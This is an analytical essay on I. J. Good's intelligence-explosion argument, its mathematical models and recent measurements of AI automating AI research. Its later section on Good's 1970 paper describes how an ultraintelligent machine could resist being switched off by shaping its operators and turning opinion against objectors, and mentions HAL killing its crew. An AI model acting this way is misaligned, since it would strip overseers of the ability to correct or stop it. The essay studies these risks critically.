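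He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected early forecasts about AI, gives Good's estimate of the cost as $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good based the estimate on the ten billion neurons he attributed to the human cortex. He added that it might be too high, because electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons.

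### The paper of 1965

Good developed the 1965 paper from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," which he changed his mind about much later. He never properly defended this claim. He came closest when he said that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the social problems it would itself cause. He did not say which of these problems would otherwise kill us, or why the machine had to come early.

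The argument for the explosion takes up a single paragraph, and its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
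5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step needs some filling in, because Good does not say what the new machines would be better than. Presumably the people who built the first ultraintelligent machine built the best one they could. The machine surpasses them as a designer, so it can design something better than their best, and their best is the machine itself. In symbols that are not Good's, let $h$ be the ability of the best human designers, and let $f(x)$ be the design ability of the best machine that a designer of ability $x$ can produce. The first ultraintelligent machine has ability $f(h)$, and by definition this is greater than $h$. If better designers always produce better designers, then

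$$h < f(h) < f(f(h)) < f(f(f(h))) < \dots$$

The first inequality follows from the definition, and all the others follow from the assumption about designers. The chain shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much or how soon, so the steps don't fully justify the word "explosion". In a note to the 1962 essay, Good had explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. He was describing a high speed, and left readers to assume that it would keep rising.

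The proviso in the last step is odd because Good expects the machine not only to obey but also to tell people how to control it, so they have to trust its advice before they have any control. Gizmodo points out that people who quote the paragraph usually leave out the proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence. Omitting the proviso makes Good's conditional promise unconditional. For example, the quotation in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stops at the words "need ever make", although MIRI works on the dangers of advanced AI.

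Good also answered an objection B. V. Bowden had made on British television in August 1962. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. If so, nobody with the choice would stop at the human level. This estimate is more cautious than the small percentage he had allowed for the baby Newton three years earlier, though he offered no more evidence for it.

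### What the machine would be worth

Good tried to work out the machine's value because it would be expensive. An economist named Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, about £100 million, to build it.

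On these figures, the prize is a billion times the stake, so the stake would be worth paying even for a one-in-a-billion chance of success, provided that a successful machine could be expected to do more good than harm. Suppose that a successful machine has a 60% chance of being worth one megakeynes and a 40% chance of doing the same amount of damage. Its average value is then 0.2 megakeynes, and the project is still a bargain. If the two chances are swapped, the average is minus 0.2 megakeynes, and it would be wrong to build the machine even if it cost nothing. Whether the machine turns out well therefore matters far more than its cost, but Good mentioned that question only in passing.

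Good listed some of the problems an ultraintelligent machine might raise. People might become redundant, and if the machine could feel pain, it was unclear whether its owners should dismantle it when it became obsolete. He knew these remarks might seem fanciful to some readers, but said that to him they seemed "very real and urgent".

### The brain theory

Most of the paper is about how the brain remembers and understands, because Good thought designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, thought, or both. He started from a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a familiar word or idea corresponds to an *assembly*, a large group of neurons that fire together for up to half a second and suppress other assemblies while they do. Good added *subassemblies*, smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly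 as a whole has stopped firing. The active subassemblies influence which assembly fires next, so recent thoughts help retrieve a memory, much as index terms help retrieve a document in a library. On this theory, the meaning of a sentence is physically the set of subassemblies it leaves active. Storing meanings instead of wordings saves space, because if each idea could be worded in a hundred ways, connecting two ideas would take 10,000 links ($100 \times 100$) between wordings instead of one link between meanings.

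Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow if an ultraintelligent machine existed. This argument does not depend on his brain theory, which he included to make it believable that such a machine could exist. He expected the machine to be a vast artificial neural network, with millions of units working at once and perhaps tiny radio transmitters instead of wires. It would learn language as a child does, from reward and punishment, so he thought its builders would not have to solve every problem about meaning first. Good did not say so, but this also makes docility harder to guarantee, because a machine that learns like a child may learn something its teachers did not intend.

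### From Campbell's plots to an argument

After stating the argument, Good wrote that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He was crediting fiction with having the idea first. But he did not name a writer, and his list of more than one hundred references includes no fiction, so the paper gives no evidence that he had read Campbell.

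Good mainly added a reason why one machine can design a better one. In "The Metal Horde" this happens because a man states a problem wrongly and gets a machine with an unexpected talent. Readers cannot learn from the story whether real machines would do the same. Good gives an argument, so anyone who rejects his conclusion must hold that an ultraintelligent machine is impossible, that designing machines takes something besides intellect, or that better designers do not always produce better designers.

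Good's definition also means the machine needs no human help, since it surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. The machines in Campbell's "The Last Evolution" cannot make intuitive leaps, so they depend on a human, Roal, for the crucial idea. Good's argument is simpler as a result, but he assumed from the start an ability that Campbell's machines never achieved.

Good hardly improved on Campbell's treatment of control. He wrote of the aim of serving human beings in 1959, "properly 'motivated'" machines in 1962 and docility in 1965, but he did not explain how to produce any of them. Campbell at least imagined a maker getting it wrong, when F-2 builds the white globe and has to dodge its fire, whereas Good mentioned that danger only in a subordinate clause of his 1965 paper.

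### How the dates turned out

Good made four forecasts between 1959 and 1970. The last comes from a later paper, and Muehlhauser quotes it as "c. 1994 ± 10".

| Year | What Good expected | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1988, most likely around 1978 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and the explosion | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not before the end of the twentieth century |
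| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

All these dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Others were optimistic too, since Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but Good was more optimistic than most people in the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. In 1970, Good had forecast a machine far beyond that level in about 24 years.

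The failed dates do not refute the argument, which is about what an ultraintelligent machine would do, but they do count against Good's way of estimating when one would be built. He counted the neurons in the brain and asked how soon, and how cheaply, engineers could make that many components. That method gives little basis for estimating how long people will take to learn how to connect them. He was too optimistic even about the components. He was sure that large computers would run at a billion pulses a second by 1980, but commercial processors reached that speed only around 2000.

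He guessed the design much better than the dates. The language models of the 2020s do not use radio transmitters, but they are very large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware and learn partly by reinforcement.

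## Whether Good's argument holds

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, but he did not say how much better, or how soon. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply these details in *The Singularity* (2010), which breaks Good's basic argument into premises that a critic can attack one at a time. A footnote mentions Campbell's "The Last Evolution" as an antecedent.

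### The premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* is more intelligent than any human, and *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
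4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he is far more cautious than Good. Each line of his argument also holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as disasters, unwillingness or active prevention. He thought unwillingness and prevention were the most likely obstacles. But when he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Butler had made much the same argument about competition in *Erewhon*.

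Good's paragraph supports only premise 3, since it starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone. For premise 1, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. This is a good reason to think AI is possible, but a poor basis for predicting when it will arrive. For premise 2, he argues that people will probably reach AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Programming is more promising, because programmers can improve almost any program they have written. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron might not be extendible, since a more exact copy would be no more intelligent.

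The argument depends most on premise 3. Chalmers imagines a sequence of systems, each of which designs the next, that reaches AI++ only if every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this condition the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Good assumed something weaker, that a better designer produces a better designer by some amount or other. That isn't enough. Suppose that the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, the one after that gains 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, forever, as Good said it would. Yet the total never gets past about 21% above the starting point:

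$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

### How quickly the steps come

Proportionate gains could still arrive too slowly to count as an explosion, so the time between them matters as well. Suppose that the first step takes a year and that each generation designs twice as fast as the last. If every step takes the same amount of work, the steps take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the total stays under two years however many generations there are:

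$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

If each step also takes three times as much work as the last, the first three steps take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and the tenth takes more than 38. The machines still double in speed at each step, but the work grows faster than their speed. If the work exactly doubles at each step, every step takes one year.

A single equation covers all these cases. Let $I$ be intelligence, $k$ a constant that sets the initial pace, and $r$ the strength with which intelligence feeds back into its own growth:

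$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^{\,r}$$

When $r$ is below 1, $I$ keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. When $r$ equals 1, the percentage rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. When $r$ is above 1, the percentage rate rises, and if $I$ starts at 1, it reaches infinity after $1/(k(r-1))$ years. In the table, all three cases start at $I = 1$ and initially grow at 50% a year.

| $r$ | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
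|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 148 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 20 | Infinite after 2 years |

If each doubling of intelligence takes $w$ times as much work as the last, and design speed is proportional to intelligence, then $r = 2 - \log_2 w$. Constant work gives $r = 2$, doubling work gives $r = 1$, and tripling work gives $r \approx 0.4$. Good's argument therefore allows ideas to get harder to find, but it requires the difficulty to less than double each time the designers' ability doubles.

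The outcome depends on $k$ as well as $r$. With a large enough $k$, even a process that is slowing down could do a century's research in a year before it fades. The rows of the table hardly differ for the first year, so early measurements are little help in telling which row applies.

### Solomonoff's equations

The American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had put a loop of this kind into equations long before Chalmers wrote, and Chalmers credits him with the argument about ever-shorter steps. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. He let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the yearly spending on artificial computer scientists:

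$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

Spending adds machines to the community, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The community in turn makes computing cheaper, at a rate proportional to its size. Solomonoff chose $A$ so that a community of human size would halve the cost every four years, as he thought it was doing at the time. Together the equations give

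$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A\,(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Once $c$ is large, the squared term dominates and growth has $r = 2$, so $c$ reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive spending. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, this takes about 11 years. Cutting the spending by 90% lengthens that to only about 21 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He estimated that 10,000 such machines would cost $100 million by 2025, and that the "infinity point" would come about 11 years later. He did not believe in the infinity, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

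Solomonoff's questionable assumption is in the equation for $x$. He assumed that a community twice the size makes computing cheaper twice as fast, so every halving of the cost takes the same amount of research, no matter how many halvings came before. This is the case of constant work per step. He gave little reason for it beyond the industry's past success, which he admitted left us with only "a faith" in technologies nobody had discovered yet.

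### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of these models treat intelligence, or the capacity for research, as a single number. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in an article on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, but only by comparing levels of intelligence, and it leaves intelligence itself undefined. In a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that intelligence is always suited to a particular situation. He also argued that most of what we call human intelligence lies in our culture and tools rather than in individual brains, so a superior brain would achieve much less by itself than Good supposed.

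Chalmers replied that the argument does not need intelligence at all. It needs only some ability, $G$, such that a system with more of it can build systems with still more. Programming is a plausible candidate. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and each such program can write a better one, then programming ability will explode whether or not general intelligence exists. But few people care about programming for its own sake. We care about abilities such as curing diseases and winning wars, which will explode only if they rise along with $G$. Chalmers suspected that enough of them would, but left the question open.

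*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in an economic model. It separates the narrow capabilities that help AI systems improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into further progress. AI could therefore improve rapidly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and making programs faster, and much more slowly at everything else.

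Good's definition avoids this difficulty, but it also means that his argument applies only once an ultraintelligent machine exists. Real AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, so an explosion could start earlier than he thought, from a machine that is superhuman at programming but poor at much else. It could also stay confined to what that machine is good at.

The choice of scale is a further problem. A quantity that doubles every year is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the same history can look like accelerating growth on one scale and steady growth on another. Chalmers conceded that his argument will succeed on some measures of intelligence and fail on others. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring something concrete, algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls. The time needed to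 train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" that the growth the hypothesis requires is implausible, partly because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chollet similarly argued that scientific progress has stayed roughly steady, even though scientists have always used their results to do better science and there are far more of them than there used to be.

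In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work and object to Good's word "unquestionably" because better machines need not lead to an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find.

Chalmers thought that, if anything, a 10% gain in ability would bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His example was that Turing designed a computer when an average human, whose ability he considered only relatively slightly different, would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing was also a trained mathematician working at the right moment with other people's results, and the average person of 1936 had none of those advantages.

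The chip figures provide a better reply. Density doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period, so an 18-fold rise in research means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before, far less than the 100% increase that would bring $r$ down to 1. If research effort had doubled along with chip density, as it does in Solomonoff's equations, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty. Human research effort couldn't grow this way because a better chip doesn't double the number of people who design chips. So the objection shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder faster than machines would get better at finding them.

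Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another produces. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency (no longer Solomonoff's constant), $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which researchers add to it, and $C$ for AI capabilities. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

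The first term measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones when the number of researchers stays the same. Historical estimates put it below 1, which is the objection in mathematical form. The product measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make better AI, and better AI finds more algorithms. If the first term is 0.7, for example, the product has to be more than 0.3. The whole left-hand side corresponds to $r$. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model, in which automating research tasks offsets diminishing returns and also increases how much one field of research helps another.

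Whether the loop is strong enough depends largely on the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency rises for each 1% of extra research effort. If machines did all the research, and doubling efficiency doubled their effort, progress would accelerate whenever this return was above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from past AI research, according to Dong Jing's Chinese news report on the paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026). If machines did all the research and such returns continued, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a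 half.

Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1 because they assume that efficiency and effort have each been tripling every year. But they also list an estimate, counting every part of the process, that efficiency rises tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, the return would be about 2.1. The available figures therefore range from the borderline of 1 to well above it.

### Do experiments and hardware hold machines back?

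Machines that think faster still have to wait for other things, as ENIAC waited for the people who prepared its problems.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this argument at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson held that progress comes from many small innovations across the economy, so no single machine or team could pull far ahead of the rest by improving itself. Yudkowsky replied that a machine able to rewrite its own design would be a new kind of process. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to abilities that no other ape approaches. Since then, progress in AI has needed thousands of researchers and vast numbers of chips, which partly supports Hanson. It doesn't settle the dispute, because people did nearly all the research until recently, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what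 happens when machines do it.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate a bottleneck with an example in which training a model takes two processes, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing for that process by a factor of a thousand, the total falls only by about half. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which they call a growth spurt. A natural ceiling has the same effect, since software that already runs at 50% of the best possible speed can only get twice as fast.

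Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. A million artificial researchers with no chips to test their ideas on might achieve little more than a thousand would. Cleverer researchers may need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how far cleverness can replace computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to estimate this from the laboratories' spending, but their results were inconclusive.

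There is also evidence that many of the best algorithms of recent years help mainly in very large models. If so, a machine that invented brilliant algorithms would soon have to wait for more chips to run them on. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they might have found different ones.

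In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered whether better software could cause an explosion without additional chips. They examined two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the cost of experiments, and concluded that possible workarounds could let the feedback continue. This counters the claim that the bottlenecks make a software explosion impossible, but it doesn't show that the workarounds would work well enough to sustain the feedback.

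Better AI can also earn money that buys more chips, which would ease the shortage. This route is slower, and local opposition can block it. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This opposition counts as one of Chalmers's defeaters, even though it probably wasn't motivated by worry about an intelligence explosion.

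### What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

Until 2025, people on both sides had to rely on evidence from other industries and the history of algorithms. Now AI systems do some AI research, and several groups have tried to measure how much.

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 its AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This figure doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the total amount of work is fixed and that 26% takes no time, the whole gets done only about 1.35 times as fast, because people still have to do the other 74%. AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger.

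OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the median researcher thinks agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

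These are the companies' figures about their own products, and their researchers' impressions are not very reliable evidence. Cunningham and colleagues mention an influential 2025 study which found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, judges the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting how automated AI research will develop, and says this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

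Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, ran a test from outside the companies. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after trying them on poor or made-up data. They left more than half of one budget unspent. These agents had promising ideas but lacked the judgement to pursue them, unlike the machines in "The Last Evolution", which can work out anything except the crucial idea. The test covered only two cases, though, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

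Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. With a return to research of 1, they found that each additional point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. For comparison, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Over about 16 points of progress since February 2025, Anthropic's staff went from little measurable benefit to a reported fourfold gain in productivity, which works out at 9% a point:

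$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The gain would have had to be about tenfold to reach 15% a point. They therefore concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the effect of each point was probably growing. This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If the return is 2.1, as the higher estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again.

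Staff of METR, which measures what AI systems can do and employs Cunningham, later examined internal data at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their main result in his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 times or more. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He also concedes that the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test.

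A doubling of the pace is important, but it doesn't show that $r$ is above 1. The condition for an explosion assumes that people, chips and money stay the same, but all three have been growing quickly. OpenAI reported, for example, that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In the growth equation, this is a rise in $k$, which would speed up progress even if $r$ were 0.5. Progress would slow again once the spending levelled off.

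To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how much of the speed-up came from additional chips and staff, and whether any bottleneck was getting worse. METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), Anthropic wanted to keep information from its competitors. METR acknowledged in the summary that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

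## Good on motives and control, and his change of mind

In 1965 Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to be docile, but he did not explain how to make it so. He came back to the problem several times before he died in 2009, and became much less hopeful about it.

### Advice for *2001: A Space Odyssey*

Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew. Accounts disagree about when he did this. Virginia Tech's library dates the work to before he left Oxford for the university, where he taught from July 1967. The Telegraph's obituary, *Professor Jack Good*, calls it one of his first assignments in America. If the obituary is right, Good joined no more than nine months before the film opened in April 1968 and could hardly have changed much.

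Neither account records what he told Kubrick. The library's statement that HAL "presumably owed much" to him is a guess. So is the inference, in an obituary reproduced in MacTutor's *Irving John "Jack" Good*, that he must have seemed the obvious man to consult, given what he had published.

His place in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name is better documented. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* quotes the novel's passage on HAL's origins, in which Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky show in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically to suit any learning program. Good later wished that Clarke had written "1990s", which would have matched the forecast Good made in 1970.

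In the film, HAL turns on the crew after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, and the survivor ends the danger by disconnecting it. The off switch still works, as long as someone survives to use it. Good was less confident that people could stop a dangerous machine by switching it off.

### The paper of 1970

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had not yet arrived. The historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi (2022) recalls that the sequence led to a machine that would spontaneously say "Cogito ergo sum" (I think, therefore I am) and, soon afterwards, "I am that I am", God's words to Moses in Exodus.

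Historians, however, noticed the paper because it mentioned a classified wartime machine. Ceruzzi calls this the first public discussion of Colossus. Ward (2013), in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*, describes it as one of the clues Brian Randell found while investigating Turing's war work.

Good raised the subject of ultraintelligent machines again mainly because he wanted people to prepare for them. In extracts printed in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he argued that even a small chance of having such a machine soon made it worth considering, because the effects would be so enormous, "good or bad". He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose. The deadline fits his forecast that the machine would arrive in 1984 at the earliest.

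To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that the machine has a 1% chance of arriving soon and killing everyone, and that early discussion would prevent one such disaster in a hundred. The discussion then lowers the chance that everyone is killed by one in ten thousand. The world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970, so this would save 370,000 lives on average, which would easily justify the cost of an association.

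The second number is doubtful, because people who discuss safeguards before anyone knows how the machine will work may achieve nothing useful, and if so the size of the stakes makes no difference. One can also defend almost any precaution by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss. This objection applies less to Good than his wording suggests, because he thought the machine would probably arrive within a few decades and offered the small chance as a concession to sceptics. Nothing seems to have come of the association by his deadline.

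The paper also proposed what Good called press-button peace, based on computerised cooperation between countries. In 1962 he had hoped that American and Russian machines would merge, and he evidently still thought computers might bring rival governments together.

### The power switch

Turing had mentioned turning off the power to keep machines subservient, and by 1970 Good had heard others suggest it too. He thought the problem was "not as simple as that". A switch protects people only if someone is willing and able to use it. People would take an ultraintelligent machine's advice because it was usually good, and some of that advice could be about the machine's own staff. Over time the machine could arrange to have operators who didn't want to stop it, and then do without human operators. Meanwhile, it could turn opinion against anyone who objected.

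*AI Risk & Opportunity* lists this as a new idea of 1970, but Asimov had come close to it twenty years earlier with the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict". Good applied the idea to the off switch and reached a gloomier conclusion because, unlike Asimov's Susan Calvin, he did not assume that engineers had built in a rule against harm. Vinge later argued against confinement in a similar way.

People could block the route Good described by giving the machine no say over its own guards, much as courts do not let defendants choose their judges. The rule would be sensible, but someone would have to recognise every piece of advice that affected the guards, including advice about budgets or elections. A machine that understood institutions better than its overseers could find connections they missed.

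Good also assumed that the machine would want to stay switched on, which is plausible for almost any machine with a task to finish.

Good concluded that we must, "if possible", keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", "just as we should with politicians". The comparison fits in that politicians also gain influence over the people who are supposed to restrain them. But voters judge politicians partly by their record and can remove the ones they misjudged. If Good was right about the switch, nobody could remove the machine, so people would have to judge its motives correctly beforehand. He conceded, by writing "if possible", that they might have no way to do so.

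### A world with nobody in it

Good also asked whether it would be bad if machines replaced us. He imagined people becoming redundant and then extinct, while the machines carried on a complex and interesting society. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, this would be a "zombie world", and apparently a pointless one, since nobody would be there to take an interest in it.

George Eliot had imagined unconscious successors to humanity in 1879. Good went further and tried to put a value on a world of such successors. It would contain no experience, and therefore no happiness or suffering, so he gave it a utility of zero. He thought that many human societies had scored below zero, and were therefore worse than this zombie world, because most of their members lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

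If 990 people in a society of 1,000 have lives worth minus 1 each and the other 10 have lives worth plus 20 each, the total is $-990 + 200 = -790$. That is worse than nothing, even though adding values this way allows one person's pleasure to make up for another's misery.

But a decision about whether to let machines take over should compare the zombie world with the future people would otherwise have had, not with past tyrannies. If that future is worth more than zero, the zombie world is a loss, however wretched life was under the pharaohs. Good's figure also leaves out any suffering on the way to extinction.

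The value of a machine society depends on whether the machines are conscious, and Good did not claim to know. He wrote in 1962 that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. If they can, their society could be worth far more than ours or far less. Asking them would not help much, because a machine that says "I think, therefore I am" might say it without experiencing anything. Campbell ended "The Last Evolution" with the claim that the machines were better than man, without considering whether they experienced anything.

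### Asking the machine about ethics

To give a machine good motives, people need some idea of what good motives are. Good took this up in a 1982 paper on ethical machines. He observed that the problems of philosophy were nowhere near solved after 2,500 years, and asked whether we had to solve them before we could design an adequate ethical machine. He wrote that one alternative, building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve these problems, "cannot be ruled out".

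If philosophers have failed because the questions are too hard for human minds, a better mind may succeed, and waiting for philosophers could mean waiting forever. The plan fails if the questions have no answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006). He thought a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, but only to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking.

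The plan is circular. We want the machine's answer so that we can make a machine ethical, but we have no reason to trust the answer unless the machine that gives it is already honest and well disposed. The answer is also hard to check. Anyone can check a claimed factor of a large number by doing the division, but we can check a machine's theory of ethics only by comparing it with our own moral opinions. If the theory agrees with them, we learn little, and if it disagrees, we cannot tell whether it is a discovery, a mistake or a lie.

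Even a correct answer would not be enough, because a machine could work out what is right without being motivated to do it, as a historian can understand a religion without believing it. Bostrom left the choice of a superintelligence's original motives to its designers. He also warned against thinking of it as a mere tool, because it could act on its own initiative. Good's plan needs a machine that waits for the question, answers truthfully and then lets people act on the answer.

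This suggests that the first machine does not have to be ethical in every respect, if its builders can make it truthful and keep it from acting on its own. That requires less than a complete moral theory, though nobody in 1982 knew how to do it. Such a machine would also be docile in much the same sense that Good asked for in 1965, so people would again need part of the solution before they could safely ask the machine for the rest.

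His premise is open to question too. Parents raise decent children without having settled the foundations of ethics, so perhaps a machine could behave acceptably without a finished theory. But children have limited power and grow up among people who can correct them. Good's own argument about the switch gives reason to doubt that people could correct an ultraintelligent machine for long.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

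The Golden Rule is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. Good is supposed to have proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule" for beings of unequal ability: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you.

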